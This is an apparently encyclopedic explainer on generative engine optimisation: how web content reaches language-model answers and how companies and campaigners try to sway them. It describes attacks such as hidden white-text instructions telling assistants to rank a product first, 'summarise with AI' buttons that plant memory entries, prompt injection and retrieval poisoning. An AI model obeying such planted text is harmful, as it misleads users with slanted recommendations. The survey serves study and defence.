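# Deliberate manipulation of language model outputs through content written for training and retrieval

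## How published text reaches a language model's answer

Some text on the web is written mainly for language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. Companies publish such text in the hope that chatbots will recommend their products, while campaigners and states publish it to change chatbots' answers about disputed subjects. The practice ranges from tidying a product page to fabricating information. Researchers distinguish attempts to be included in an answer from attempts to influence what the answer claims.

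Four parties usually have a stake in a language model's answer. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a user, Alice, who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair. Alice wants neutral advice, and the engine provider, OpenAI, wants to give her a helpful answer. The content owner, a chair retailer, wants visibility and sales, and has hired a firm, the optimiser, to make its chairs more likely to appear in the answer. The retailer and the optimiser cannot see inside the engine and can only send it questions and read its answers.

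Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of changing web pages, and the links that point to them, so that a search engine ranks the pages higher. It works on signals such as keywords, links and content quality. A search engine gives the searcher a list of results to choose from, whereas a generative engine is a search tool or chatbot that finds web pages and writes one answer from them, often with citations. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which grew out of SEO, means changing content so that generative engines retrieve, cite or recommend it more often.

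### Training data, retrieval and memory

Published text can reach a language model's answer through the data the developer trained the model on, documents the system retrieves when a user asks a question, or notes the assistant has kept from earlier conversations with that user.

Developers collect web pages in bulk and train the model to predict their text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and determine its output. The weights contain no catalogue of pages and addresses, so a claim from training data normally appears in an answer without a source. This route is slow, because a page published today has no effect until the developer trains a model on a later collection of text and releases it. The page's influence is also diluted, because it is one document among an enormous number. Deleting the page after training does not change the weights.

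A model can also recognise a product without recommending it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies, including a test by Sharma on 112 startups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the startups' products when asked about them by name, but mentioned only 3.32% when asked for a type of product. For Perplexity, which is built around web search, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. Sharma's test is a single preprint on two systems, and they may have recognised some products by searching for the name rather than from their weights.

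Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question. The engine places them in the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it answers: the provider's instructions, the question, the fetched documents and any stored notes. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so a new page can influence answers as soon as the engine has indexed it. The answer often links to the page. The effect ends when the page leaves the index, unless copies survive elsewhere.

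OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect text that may go into training, and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search results. A site owner can allow one and block the other, and a change to the rule for OAI-SearchBot takes effect in about 24 hours. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third program, ChatGPT-User, opens a page when a user's request calls for it, and the site's rules for crawlers may not apply to those visits.

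Memory is the newest route and affects one user at a time. Many assistants now store facts about a user, such as their preferred style, details of past projects and standing instructions ("always respond formally"), and add them to the context of later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add entries of their own through website buttons that offer to summarise the page with AI. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it treats the entry from then on as the user's own preference, so one click could affect its answer to Alice's question about chairs weeks later.

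Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and counted about 50 such requests from 31 real companies, in fields that included health and finance. They did not measure how many requests led to a saved entry or changed a later recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Users can delete such an entry if they think to look for it and find it.

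### One question, step by step

Most current attempts at influence target retrieval, which happens in stages. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best view of these stages in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search queries and results behind the answers.

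When Alice asks about chairs, the engine may answer from the model's weights without searching, and then nothing the retailer has published recently affects the answer. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent 32 German-language questions to ChatGPT up to ten times each in March 2026, and 57.8% of the runs came back with no citations. They attribute this to ChatGPT not having searched. The figure doesn't describe ChatGPT in general, though it has since been repeated as if it did. The questions came from four Swiss consumer markets, and some of them hardly need a search, such as one asking for the difference between a notebook and a laptop.

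Later evidence suggests the opposite for questions that call for a list, such as five robot vacuum cleaners for a flat with pets. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 such questions to ChatGPT in July 2026 and let it choose whether to search. It searched in most runs. For a retailer who cares about questions like "which chair should I buy", this result is probably the better guide.

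Whether a model searches depends as much on the model as on the question. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their programming interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Part of the difference comes from providers' standing instructions about when to search. To measure this, the researchers swapped instructions between OpenAI models. The model o4-mini fell from 634 searches to 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, while GPT-5.3-chat rose only from 140 to 169 under o4-mini's. The model's own disposition therefore affects how often it searches more than the instructions do. In the donated logs, only about 6% of all ChatGPT turns involved a search, though that share has been rising.

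If the engine does search, it rarely uses the user's own words. It writes its own queries, mostly under 10 to 15 words long, based on the latest message and the earlier conversation. It often sends several at once, which is called query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. A page can therefore enter an answer by matching a query the user never typed. Amani and colleagues also found that later queries take up words from earlier results and become more specific about dates, places and names. A page that appears in the first round can thus supply terms for the second.

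Each query then goes to an index, a prepared store of crawled pages. Commercial engines do not publish how they rank pages, but Wen and colleagues describe a common pattern. A fast method, such as keyword matching, first picks a manageable set of candidates. A slower and finer component, the reranker, then puts these in order. It may represent the query and each page as vectors, q and d, which are lists of numbers that encode their meaning, and score each pair by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖). The score is higher the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The engine keeps the top k pages and drops the rest.

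Google uses its core Search ranking systems to retrieve the pages its AI answers draw on. A page must be in the Search index and eligible to appear with a text snippet before an AI answer can show it.

If k is ten, the page ranked eleventh contributes nothing to the answer, but a slight gain in its score can give it some influence. Small changes in the question can have the same effect. Wen and colleagues compared the sites that seven OpenAI and Gemini models cited for 30 questions and for paraphrases of them. On the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of cited sites.

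The sites that appear in search results also differ between assistants. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results that ChatGPT and Grok receive, but Amani and colleagues found neither site in Claude's results. A comment planted on Reddit therefore has a fair chance of reaching ChatGPT or Grok this way, but almost no chance of reaching Claude. Their averages from the donated logs show that the volume of material differs too.

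| Platform | Queries per prompt | Results per prompt | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations to some of its statements. These citations don't show everything that went into the answer. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and used a language model to check each one against the retrieved pages, a method that agreed with human checkers 93% of the time. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support in pages that the engine retrieved but did not cite. Another 15% to 20% or more had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from the model's weights. These unsupported claims were also the least accurate. On ChatGPT, their average factuality score was 2.84 out of 5, compared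 with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations.

### The chance of a citation

For a content owner who wants a citation, Martinez condenses these stages into one identity, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(citation) = P(search) × P(retrieval | search) × P(citation | retrieval)

Suppose the engine searches 40% of the time when someone asks Alice's question, which is close to what Schulte and colleagues saw. Suppose also that 10% of those searches retrieve the retailer's page, and that the answer cites the page in half of those cases. The chance of a citation is then 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

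Suppose the optimiser rewrites the page so well that the answer cites it every time the engine retrieves it. The last factor doubles from 0.5 to 1, its maximum, and the overall chance doubles to 4%. Better wording cannot raise it further, because the engine does not retrieve the page the other 96% of the time. Doubling either of the other factors would have the same effect, but the retrieval factor has more room to rise. If the optimiser leaves the wording alone and raises the retrieval factor from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance becomes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12%.

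Raising one factor can also lower another. A rewrite that lifts the last factor from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers retrieval from 0.1 to 0.08 leaves the owner slightly worse off, at 1.9%. Martinez reports a similar effect in SAGEO Arena, a test environment with 171,003 documents in which Kim and colleagues included retrieval and reranking. Optimising only the body text of pages reduced their presence among the top 20 retrieved results by about 9%, their presence in the top 10 after reranking by 16%, and final citations by 6%. Most experiments on GEO skip retrieval and reranking and give the page directly to the model, so they measure only the last factor.

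The visibility reports that optimisers sell can overstate how often a site is cited if they leave out answers produced without a search. Such a report would give the retailer a citation rate of 5% (0.1 × 0.5), when the rate across everyone who asked is 2%.

The identity is a slight simplification because it assumes that engines cite only what they have retrieved. In the donated ChatGPT logs, about 5% of cited addresses did not come from the search results. More importantly, an engine can cite the retailer's page without listing the retailer's chair, let alone putting it first. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues ran each of their questions on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States. Two answers to the same question from the same engine and for the same country named a different first item 32% of the time. Even when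 ChatGPT used the same search query and cited the same sites, the items in its answers and their order did not fully match.

The identity also does not cover the other two routes. When the engine does not search, the first factor is zero for that run and the retailer's page is not cited, but Alice still gets an answer that names chairs. Those names come from the model's weights or from an entry in her assistant's memory, and she will usually see no source for them.

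## How researchers classify the influence: visibility gaming and bias injection

Visibility gaming influences whether, where and how prominently a source or brand appears in an answer. Bias injection influences what the answer asserts or favours, tilting its claims or judgements towards the interests of whoever wrote the content. The distinction is useful because an engine can cite a retailer's page and still recommend a competitor's chair. A camera maker gains visibility when a chatbot begins to cite its website. If the maker plants text that leads the chatbot to falsely call the camera waterproof, or to drop a warning about the battery, that is bias injection.

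The field has no agreed taxonomy, and no paper appears to use "visibility gaming" and "bias injection" as a pair. Researchers in search, marketing and security have each named the part they study, and some use the same word for different things. The two labels are still useful because most of this work makes the same distinction, under other names, between appearing in an answer and shaping it.

### Appearing in an answer and shaping it

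Martinez comes closest to stating the division in full, with seven quantities that describe how a source fares in a generative engine. Four concern visibility: the chance that the engine retrieves the source, its exposure in the context (such as its rank there), the chance that the answer mentions or cites it, and its prominence in the answer. A fifth, absorption, is what the source contributes to the answer's facts, wording or structure, and this is where bias can enter. The other two are fidelity, or whether the source supports the claims the answer attributes to it, and what users do next, such as clicking or buying.

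Visibility and absorption can vary independently, since an engine may cite a page without using it or base an answer on a page it never links to. Absorption is harder to measure. One published score combines a source's position, repetition, coverage and similarity to the answer's text, but a page that repeats what every other page says could score well without having changed the answer. Martinez prefers to ask the same question with and without the page and see which claims change.

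Wen, Zhang and colleagues divide the optimiser's text instead of its effects. A retrieval booster, b, is a passage that resembles the questions users may ask about a topic t. A ranking shifter, c, is a passage meant to change how the model describes and ranks the topic once the passage is in the context. The optimiser tries to make two averages as large as possible:

J_boost(b) = E[Sim(q, b)], with length(b) ≤ L

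J_shift(c | b) = E[U(q, t; C(q))]

E is the average over the questions q that users might ask, Sim is a similarity score, and L is a length limit. C(q) is the context the engine assembles for q, and U is the change in the topic's rank or exposure in the answer. For an office chair, the boosters might be many phrasings of a question about back pain, and the shifter might be a passage arguing that this chair relieves back pain best.

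This split resembles the one between visibility and bias but isn't identical, because U measures only rank and exposure. A passage that put a false claim about the chair in the answer, without moving the chair up the list, would score zero.

Research on disputed questions has measures of bias in which visibility plays no part. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, had a separate model label each answer as +1 if it supported a proposition, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it. The stance score is the mean of these labels:

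s = (1/|Q′|) Σ v(a_q)

Here v(a_q) is the label of the answer to question q, and Q′ is the set of questions that received a usable answer. If 50 of 100 answers support their propositions, 30 are neutral and 20 oppose them, s is 0.3. Q′ excludes refused questions because scoring refusals as 0 would make a system that had stopped answering look balanced.

The researchers then planted true but one-sided documents on 210 controversial questions. In ProCon, a collection of such questions, the planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of a topic's documents, and the answers of all four models tested shifted towards the planted side. Fact-checking would not have caught this, since each claim could be correct. The usual test of whether an answer is faithful to its sources would also have missed it, because an answer that accurately restates one-sided evidence passes.

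Wu and Saxena (2025) call this kind of influence epistemic bias injection, which is also the title of their paper. They define it as planting passages that are factually correct but favour one side of an open question, so that they crowd other views out of the context. To measure a passage's slant, they collect passages with different views on one question, turn each into a vector and find the direction, u, along which the vectors differ most. Because the passages share a topic, this direction should mostly reflect stance. The score of a new passage d is its position along u, PS(d) = u · E(d), where E(d) is the passage's vector.

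Across 350 passages about 50 questions, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition. Because both measures are automated, this is weaker evidence than a correlation with human ratings would be, though earlier research had compared that style of rating with human judgements.

Bias injection in the broad sense also covers false claims and slanted product advice. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) uses the same term for an experimental procedure, in which the experimenter adds a cue, such as a prestigious brand name, a false mark of authority or extra length, to an inferior option and checks whether the model still picks the best one. Here the bias is a weakness the model already has, and the cue exploits it.

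### Six things a camera maker could do

Suppose a small company makes a camera that withstands rain but takes only 250 photos per charge, and a user asks a chatbot which compact camera to take hiking. The company has at least six ways to influence the answer:

- It clarifies a muddled product page, which now states both the rain protection and the battery life plainly.
- It adds a true statistic: 970 of 1,000 cameras survived an hour of spray in a test whose records anyone can inspect.
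- It invents a review by a hiker.
- It hides a line of white text on the page, telling AI assistants to put its camera first.
- It floods forums with 300 posts that staff write under assumed names. Everything they say about the rain protection is true, and none mentions the battery.
- It has an employee edit an online encyclopedia. The employee adds a true, sourced sentence about the camera and doesn't reveal the connection.

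The clearer page mostly affects visibility, because it matches the question better. It may also change the answer, but it makes the answer more accurate, and a definition of bias that included this would cover all good writing. The statistic may get the page cited and also lead the model to favor the camera. The invented review and the forum posts are mainly bias injection. The review adds a baseless claim, while the posts make rain protection seem like what matters and draw attention away from the battery.

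The hidden line shows why visibility gaming and bias injection are hard to separate in shopping advice. When a user asks which camera to buy, putting one first means recommending it as a better fit for the user than the rest, so a company can't gain the top place without changing the recommendation. In a list of background reading on cameras, by contrast, the order of the sources implies little about which camera is good.

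Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, call this effect visibility. They added an optimised string of text to the product information of fictitious coffee machines and measured how often a model made the target machine its top recommendation. One machine had seldom appeared in the recommendations, so part of its gain was visibility in the ordinary sense. The other had usually come second, where users could already see it, so its gain was a higher ranking.

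*The Newest Techniques for Improving Visibility in LLM-Based Search*, a University of Illinois comparison by the developers of an optimisation method called CORE, uses "GEO" for inclusion in an answer and "output-ranking control" for an item's place in the recommendation. The page promotes CORE as the way to achieve that control, but the distinction is sensible. It also suggests checking whether researchers who report a gain in visibility counted citations or first places.

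### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms overlap with visibility gaming and bias injection because they name a method, a route or a motive, and not an effect.

**Prompt injection** is the method of hiding instructions in content that a model reads as data but may follow as commands. It can be used for either visibility gaming or bias injection. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a line on his website asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Microsoft's Copilot then did so, according to *When LLMs Learn to Lie* in Communications of the ACM. This was a harmless case of bias injection, whereas a line asking Bing to cite his website would have been visibility gaming.

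A **preference manipulation attack** is text on a page or in a tool description that makes a model choose the author's option over competitors. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr introduced the term in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization* (2024) and describe the attack as a mixture of prompt injection, black-hat SEO (ranking tricks that search engines forbid) and persuasion of the model. It can therefore include an outright command but doesn't have to. The camera maker's white text would qualify, and so might a passage that only argues for the camera in words chosen to sway a model.

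**Data poisoning** means adding text to training data, or to a collection a model searches, in order to change the model's output. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, distinguish it from GEO because a page rewritten for an engine need not contain false statements or embedded instructions. This distinction fits the classic attacks, which plant a wrong answer to a factual question. It fits less well with what Yang and colleagues call stance poisoning, in which they planted documents that were true but one-sided. *Confundo* (2026), which presents a method of poisoning retrieval, also treats opinion manipulation as a goal in its own right. In its example, a system that had given a balanced answer on whether AI benefits humanity argues after the poisoning that AI does not.

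**LLM grooming** is the bulk publication of political propaganda so that language models absorb it in training or retrieve it later. A camera company that floods forums does something similar for commercial gain. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network of commercial GEO articles, found that operators published on platforms that generative engines already treat as reliable instead of building their own websites. These engines add "a path that needs no reader at all", whereas campaigns aimed at people depend on readers believing that many sources are independent.

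**Directed bias attack** is a phrase of the marketing writer Duane Forrester. In *A Hidden Risk in AI Discovery*, he uses it for an attempt to damage a brand by repeating a distortion across hundreds or thousands of pages until chatbots adopt it. He lists four forms:

- data poisoning, by sheer volume of biased or misleading content
- "semantic misdirection", which ties bad associations to a product category without naming the victim
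- "authority hijacking", which relies on invented experts or research
- prompt injection

A rival could use semantic misdirection against the camera maker by repeatedly writing that small brands exaggerate their rain protection. The list includes both data poisoning and prompt injection, so the phrase describes the attacker's motive and covers any method.

Forrester presents all this as hypothetical and doesn't measure whether repetition on that scale works. The idea still draws attention to the neglected tactic of pushing a target down. Wen, Zhang and colleagues compare five academic GEO frameworks, and only one covers demoting a target as well as promoting it.

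### How two taxonomies sort the cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind, Google's Jigsaw unit and Google.org, attempted a broad classification in *Generative AI Misuse*. They sorted 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI tools for actions that may cause harm, together with attacks on the AI systems themselves.

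Their taxonomy has two branches. The first covers tactics that exploit generative AI's capabilities, such as sockpuppeting (creating synthetic online personas), falsification (fabricating evidence) and scaling (automating work to increase its volume). The second covers tactics that compromise an AI system, either by manipulating the model and its instructions, as in prompt injection, or by interfering with its training data, as in poisoning. Nearly nine in ten cases were in the first branch. Most attacks on AI systems were demonstrations by researchers, and the team found only two in the real world.

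GEO fits this scheme badly. The hiker's review counts as falsification if the camera maker asks a chatbot to invent it. If an employee types the same words, the company has used no generative AI, so the review falls outside the exploitation branch. It doesn't fit the other branch either, because a retrieved page doesn't change the model's weights, instructions or training data. The page influences the answer because the engine's developers built it to read and use web pages.

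Marchal and colleagues describe a grey area that resembles GEO, in which uses are neither overtly malicious nor against a tool's terms of service, such as mass-produced content and political image-making without disclosure. In those examples, however, the audience is people. The section on influence and manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concerns AI-generated content that changes people's beliefs or behaviour. In GEO, the text influences a model first and reaches people only through the model's answer.

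*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy made for sellers' pages, which describes the camera maker better. It groups seven techniques under three places where a seller can manipulate a text.

| Place | Technique | What the camera maker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Unsupported claim of fit | Call the battery good for a week's hike |
| Content | Omission of a caveat | Leave out the 250-photo limit |
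| Content | Flooding with weakly relevant praise | List design awards |
| Apparent support | Borrowed authority | Style its own page as an independent buyer's guide |
| Apparent support | Padding with evidence-like language | Write "experts agree" without naming any |
| Presentation to the model | Greater salience | Repeat the user's likely question as a heading |
| Presentation to the model | Instructions to the model | Tell assistants to rank the camera first |

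This classification is more precise than a single distinction between visibility and bias because it identifies which part of a text a defender should examine. But its techniques alone don't distinguish honest pages from dishonest ones. A company might also repeat the user's question as a heading to make a page clearer. Wen, Liu and colleagues treat this repetition as part of an attack when the seller uses it to promote a product that suits the user less well than another.

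### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Researchers disagree about whether GEO itself is an attack. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) classes it as "white-hat", meaning cooperative changes to content, and contrasts it with the "black-hat" injection of malicious content. Li and colleagues describe pages rewritten with GEO methods as attack documents. Since both labels are applied to the same technique, any distinction between legitimate optimization and attack has to be based on something other than technique.

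Martinez would base it on the constraints that the writer observes, and proposes four tests, all of which a page must pass:

1. **Facts preserved.** The facts and their qualifications remain true after the rewrite.
2. **Evidence authentic.** A reader can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
3. **No hidden instructions.** The page informs the user and does not issue concealed commands to the model.
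4. **Interest disclosed.** The page reveals its commercial purpose and does not invent faults in competitors.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues similarly hold that honest and malicious optimisers pursue the same objective, but that the malicious ones drop the requirement that content be true and verifiable. Some developers of GEO methods build part of this requirement into their tools. The rewriting prompts in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), for example, forbid invented quotations, fabricated sources and unverifiable numbers. But Martinez notes that the original GEO experiments added statistics and references without a strong check on their truth, so a method that researchers call white-hat can produce a page that fails the second test.

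An outsider can apply most of the tests by reading the page, but each test covers only one page at a time. Suppose the engine passes the five highest-scoring documents to the model, and one of them is an independent comparison showing that rival cameras last three times as long per charge. The camera maker then publishes five accurate, signed pages, on rain, hiking, weight, lenses and repairs, and each states the battery life correctly. If all five score slightly higher than the comparison, the comparison no longer reaches the model, and the user gets a worse answer even though every page passes all four tests.

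Wu and Saxena's one-sided passages pose the same problem, since they too can be true, verifiable and free of commands. Disclosure helps less than it seems to, because a chatbot's answer may leave out a notice at the foot of a page. Wen, Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that better filtering of false content would leave much commercial influence in place.

Li and colleagues instead write that "optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism." They credit this view to Martinez, but Martinez's text distinguishes the two by the constraints on the rewrite. Intent does affect how people judge an act. A company that misreports its product's battery life by mistake has done something different from one that lies about it, even if their pages are identical.

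An engine can't observe intent. One camera maker may publish the spray test to inform hikers and another to outsell a better camera, and most companies would have both motives. In their experiments, Li and colleagues took one page for each query, rewrote it with seven GEO methods and counted every rewritten version as an attack, regardless of intent. They counted an attack as successful when the answer used the rewritten page as a supporting source, whether or not the answer became less accurate. A defence trained on such examples could also push down an honest company's improved page. The researchers acknowledge this risk and point out that good pages also contain statistics and citations.

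Sometimes the text shows intent. Invisible writing that tells AI assistants to rank a camera first has no innocent explanation, and the requests that Microsoft found in summary buttons, to remember a company as a trusted source, leave little doubt either. But the ban on hidden instructions already covers these cases, so there is no need to establish intent. Knowing the intent would be most useful for pages that pass all four tests, where the text gives the least evidence of it.

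The outcome for the user offers another basis. Wen, Liu and colleagues compare each product with what the user asked for. They set φ(i) to 1 if product i meets every firm requirement and to 0 if it fails any. A utility score, U(i), rewards products for the requirements they meet and for their fit with weaker preferences, and subtracts penalties for problems such as missing or conflicting evidence. If r(t) is the target's rank before the rewrite and r′(t) its rank afterwards, the promotion is harmful when

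r(t) − r′(t) > 0, and either φ(t) = 0 or U(t) < U(i*)

where i* is the best product for that user. If the hiker needs 400 photos per charge and the rewrite moves the 250-photo camera from fourth place to first, then r(t) − r′(t) is 3 and φ(t) is 0, so the promotion is harmful. The formula would give the same result for five truthful pages that crowded out the independent comparison, which is the case that the four tests miss.

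The test gives that result only because someone has already decided which camera is best. Wen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 work out the users' requirements and preferences, and people checked a sample of 60 cases. That is feasible for battery life or the width of a chair, but much else has no reference ranking. As Lakkaraju told Communications of the ACM, "It often isn't clear what should appear at the top". Solis, a search practitioner quoted in PPC Land's *How brands manipulate ChatGPT to dominate AI search results*, has a less formal version of the test, which is whether brands appear in answers "for which they deserve to be shown". This version also lacks an agreed ranking, since brands and their competitors will disagree about who deserves to appear.

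The outcome test can also count a promotion as harmful when the company did nothing wrong, for example if the camera maker merely clarifies its page and an engine then ranks the camera above a better one. To avoid this confusion, Wen, Liu and colleagues include a truthful rewrite as a control in their experiments. It uses the same ten-line layout as the attacks but keeps the supported claims and the important caveat, so they can separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of tidier text.

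The four tests classify the camera maker's six actions most clearly. An action's DeepMind category often depends on who or what wrote the text.

| Action | Main effect | Martinez's four tests | Nearest DeepMind category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies a page | Visibility | Passes | None |
| Adds a true statistic | Visibility and preference | Passes | None |
| Invents a review | Bias | Fails on evidence | Falsification, if AI wrote it |
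| Hides an instruction | Bias, through the ranking | Fails on instructions | Prompt injection |
| Floods forums | Bias and visibility | Fails on disclosure, and on evidence if staff pose as customers | Sockpuppeting and scaling, if AI wrote the posts |
| Edits an encyclopedia | Bias and visibility | Fails on disclosure | Poisoning, if the edit is meant to corrupt training data |

The encyclopedia edit is the hardest to judge. Wu and Saxena mention that attackers have planted text for retrieval by editing Wikipedia pages. Developers may also train models on an encyclopedia, so a single sentence could affect outputs for a long time. Yet the sentence here is true and has a source, and if the camera is the best one for a wet hike, the user even gets a better recommendation. The concealment is still wrong, because it misleads the encyclopedia's editors about whose interest the sentence serves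 and gives the company's claim the authority of an independent reference work.

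## Generative engine optimisation: what it does and how well it works

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) gave generative engine optimisation its name in *GEO* and ran the founding experiment on whether rewriting pages for generative engines works. They reported gains in visibility of up to 40%. Martinez observes that others have often presented this figure as a promise of a high rank in ChatGPT. The experiment measured something narrower, and later tests with other measures found small gains, no gains or losses.

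### The founding experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues assembled GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 queries from nine collections. Some were real Bing and Google searches, others were Oxford essay questions, and GPT-4 wrote some of the rest. For each query, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and told it to answer from them, citing a source after every sentence. Then they had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and asked GPT-3.5 the query again with the other four pages unchanged.

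"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine ways of rewriting a web page, each separately. Three added quotations, statistics or references to other sources. One repeated keywords from the query, an old SEO trick called keyword stuffing. The other five changed the style, making the page more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words.

An answer can cite a page in several sentences, so the page has no single rank of the kind it has in search results. The researchers' main measure was therefore position-adjusted word count, which gives a source c credit for the words that cite it in an answer r:

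Imp(c, r) = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|) ÷ Σ |s|

The first sum runs over the sentences that cite c, and the second over all sentences in the answer. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position, and |S| is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. The exponential term gives later sentences less weight, because people click less on results further down a search page. The researchers then scaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

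Suppose the answer to Alice's question about office chairs has three sentences. The first has 12 words and cites the retailer, the second has 18 words and cites a review site, and the third has 10 words and cites both. Counting positions from one, the weights are e^(−1/3) = 0.717, e^(−2/3) = 0.513 and e^(−1) = 0.368. The retailer gets 12 × 0.717 + 5 × 0.368 = 10.44 weighted words, and the review site gets 18 × 0.513 + 5 × 0.368 = 11.07. Dividing both by the 40 words in the answer and scaling gives the retailer 48.5% and the review site 51.5%. Without the position weights, the retailer would have had 17 of 40 words, or 42.5%, so coming first is worth six points. (Counting positions from zero would multiply every weight by the same factor and leave the scaled shares unchanged.)

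The formula does not account for the meaning of the sentences, so 12 words warning Alice that the retailer's armrests crack give the retailer as much visibility as 12 words of praise.

The average shares for the rewritten page were as follows.

| Rewrite | Share of the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 |
| References to sources added | 24.6 |
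| More technical terms | 22.7 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| More unusual words | 20.5 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 |

The unmodified pages had a 19.3% share, close to the 20% average for five sources. Adding quotations raised the share by 7.9 points, a 41% increase and the main origin of the "up to 40%" figure. It also raised scores by 28% on a second measure, for which GPT-3.5 rated qualities such as a source's relevance and the likelihood of a click.

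Keyword stuffing probably didn't help, but the evidence that it did harm is thin. Aggarwal and colleagues also published a set of results with error ranges, in which keyword stuffing and leaving the text unchanged both scored 19.8.

Some of the gains may also have come from made-up information. In one published example, the rewriter added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

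In a further test, the researchers rewrote all five pages at once, as might happen if everyone adopted the same method. When they added references to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% on average and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues took this as a sign that optimisation could help small publishers compete with large ones. But each percentage is relative to the page's own starting share. If the fifth page started at 8% and the first at 35%, they would end at about 17% and 24%, and the first page would still be ahead.

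The team also tried some of the rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial engine. Adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1% and adding statistics raised it to 26.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9%. According to Martinez, this test had 200 examples, and the researchers uploaded the pages as files. The test therefore showed that Perplexity responds to rewritten text, but not that it would have found the text on the web.

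The 40% figure likewise applies only to a page's share of the words in an answer once the engine has retrieved the page. It doesn't mean that 40% more people will visit the page, that an engine is 40% more likely to retrieve it, or that a product will move up a list of recommendations. In Martinez's identity for the chance of a citation, this kind of rewriting affects only the last factor. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured the effect on search rankings, but they expected it to be small because a rewrite doesn't change a page's links or domain name.

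### Being found and being used

Optimised text serves two purposes. One part, which Wen and colleagues call a retrieval booster, helps the engine find the text. Another part, the ranking shifter, changes what the model does with it. On the retailer's page, a heading could be the booster and the paragraph below it the shifter.

All five academic frameworks that Wen and colleagues compare assume that the engine has already found the text, so they test only how the text affects the answer. Newer methods often keep this assumption. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos, 2026) presents a method that infers from a page's topics what readers might want to know and adds the missing facts. The method raised word-based visibility scores by up to 15.9%, but in tests that again used a fixed set of five pages.

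Commercial optimisers cannot make this assumption, because their clients' pages compete with the whole web. Wen and colleagues reconstructed the methods of four such firms, Profound, Goodie, AirOps and AthenaHQ, from their websites and blogs. The firms have a language model write many versions of the questions customers might ask, and a promotional passage for each. They publish these pairs on the client's site and on outside platforms, such as Reddit, that engines tend to cite on the topic. They then repeatedly ask the engines these questions, track which brands and pages appear, and adjust. This covers both jobs, but the firms disclose few technical details. This kind of tracking also has no control group, so if a client's visibility rises, the cause might be the new text or a change in the engine.

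There is some evidence that being found matters more. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, analysed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini for the optimisation company Aiso. GPT mentioned a client's brand in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search steps, and in 49.0% when it cited the website without having searched for the brand by name. A score for how well the client's best page matched the question predicted whether GPT would cite the site little better than chance. These are correlations from a vendor's own data, and a well-known brand might be both easier to find and more likely to be mentioned anyway.

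### Learning what an engine prefers

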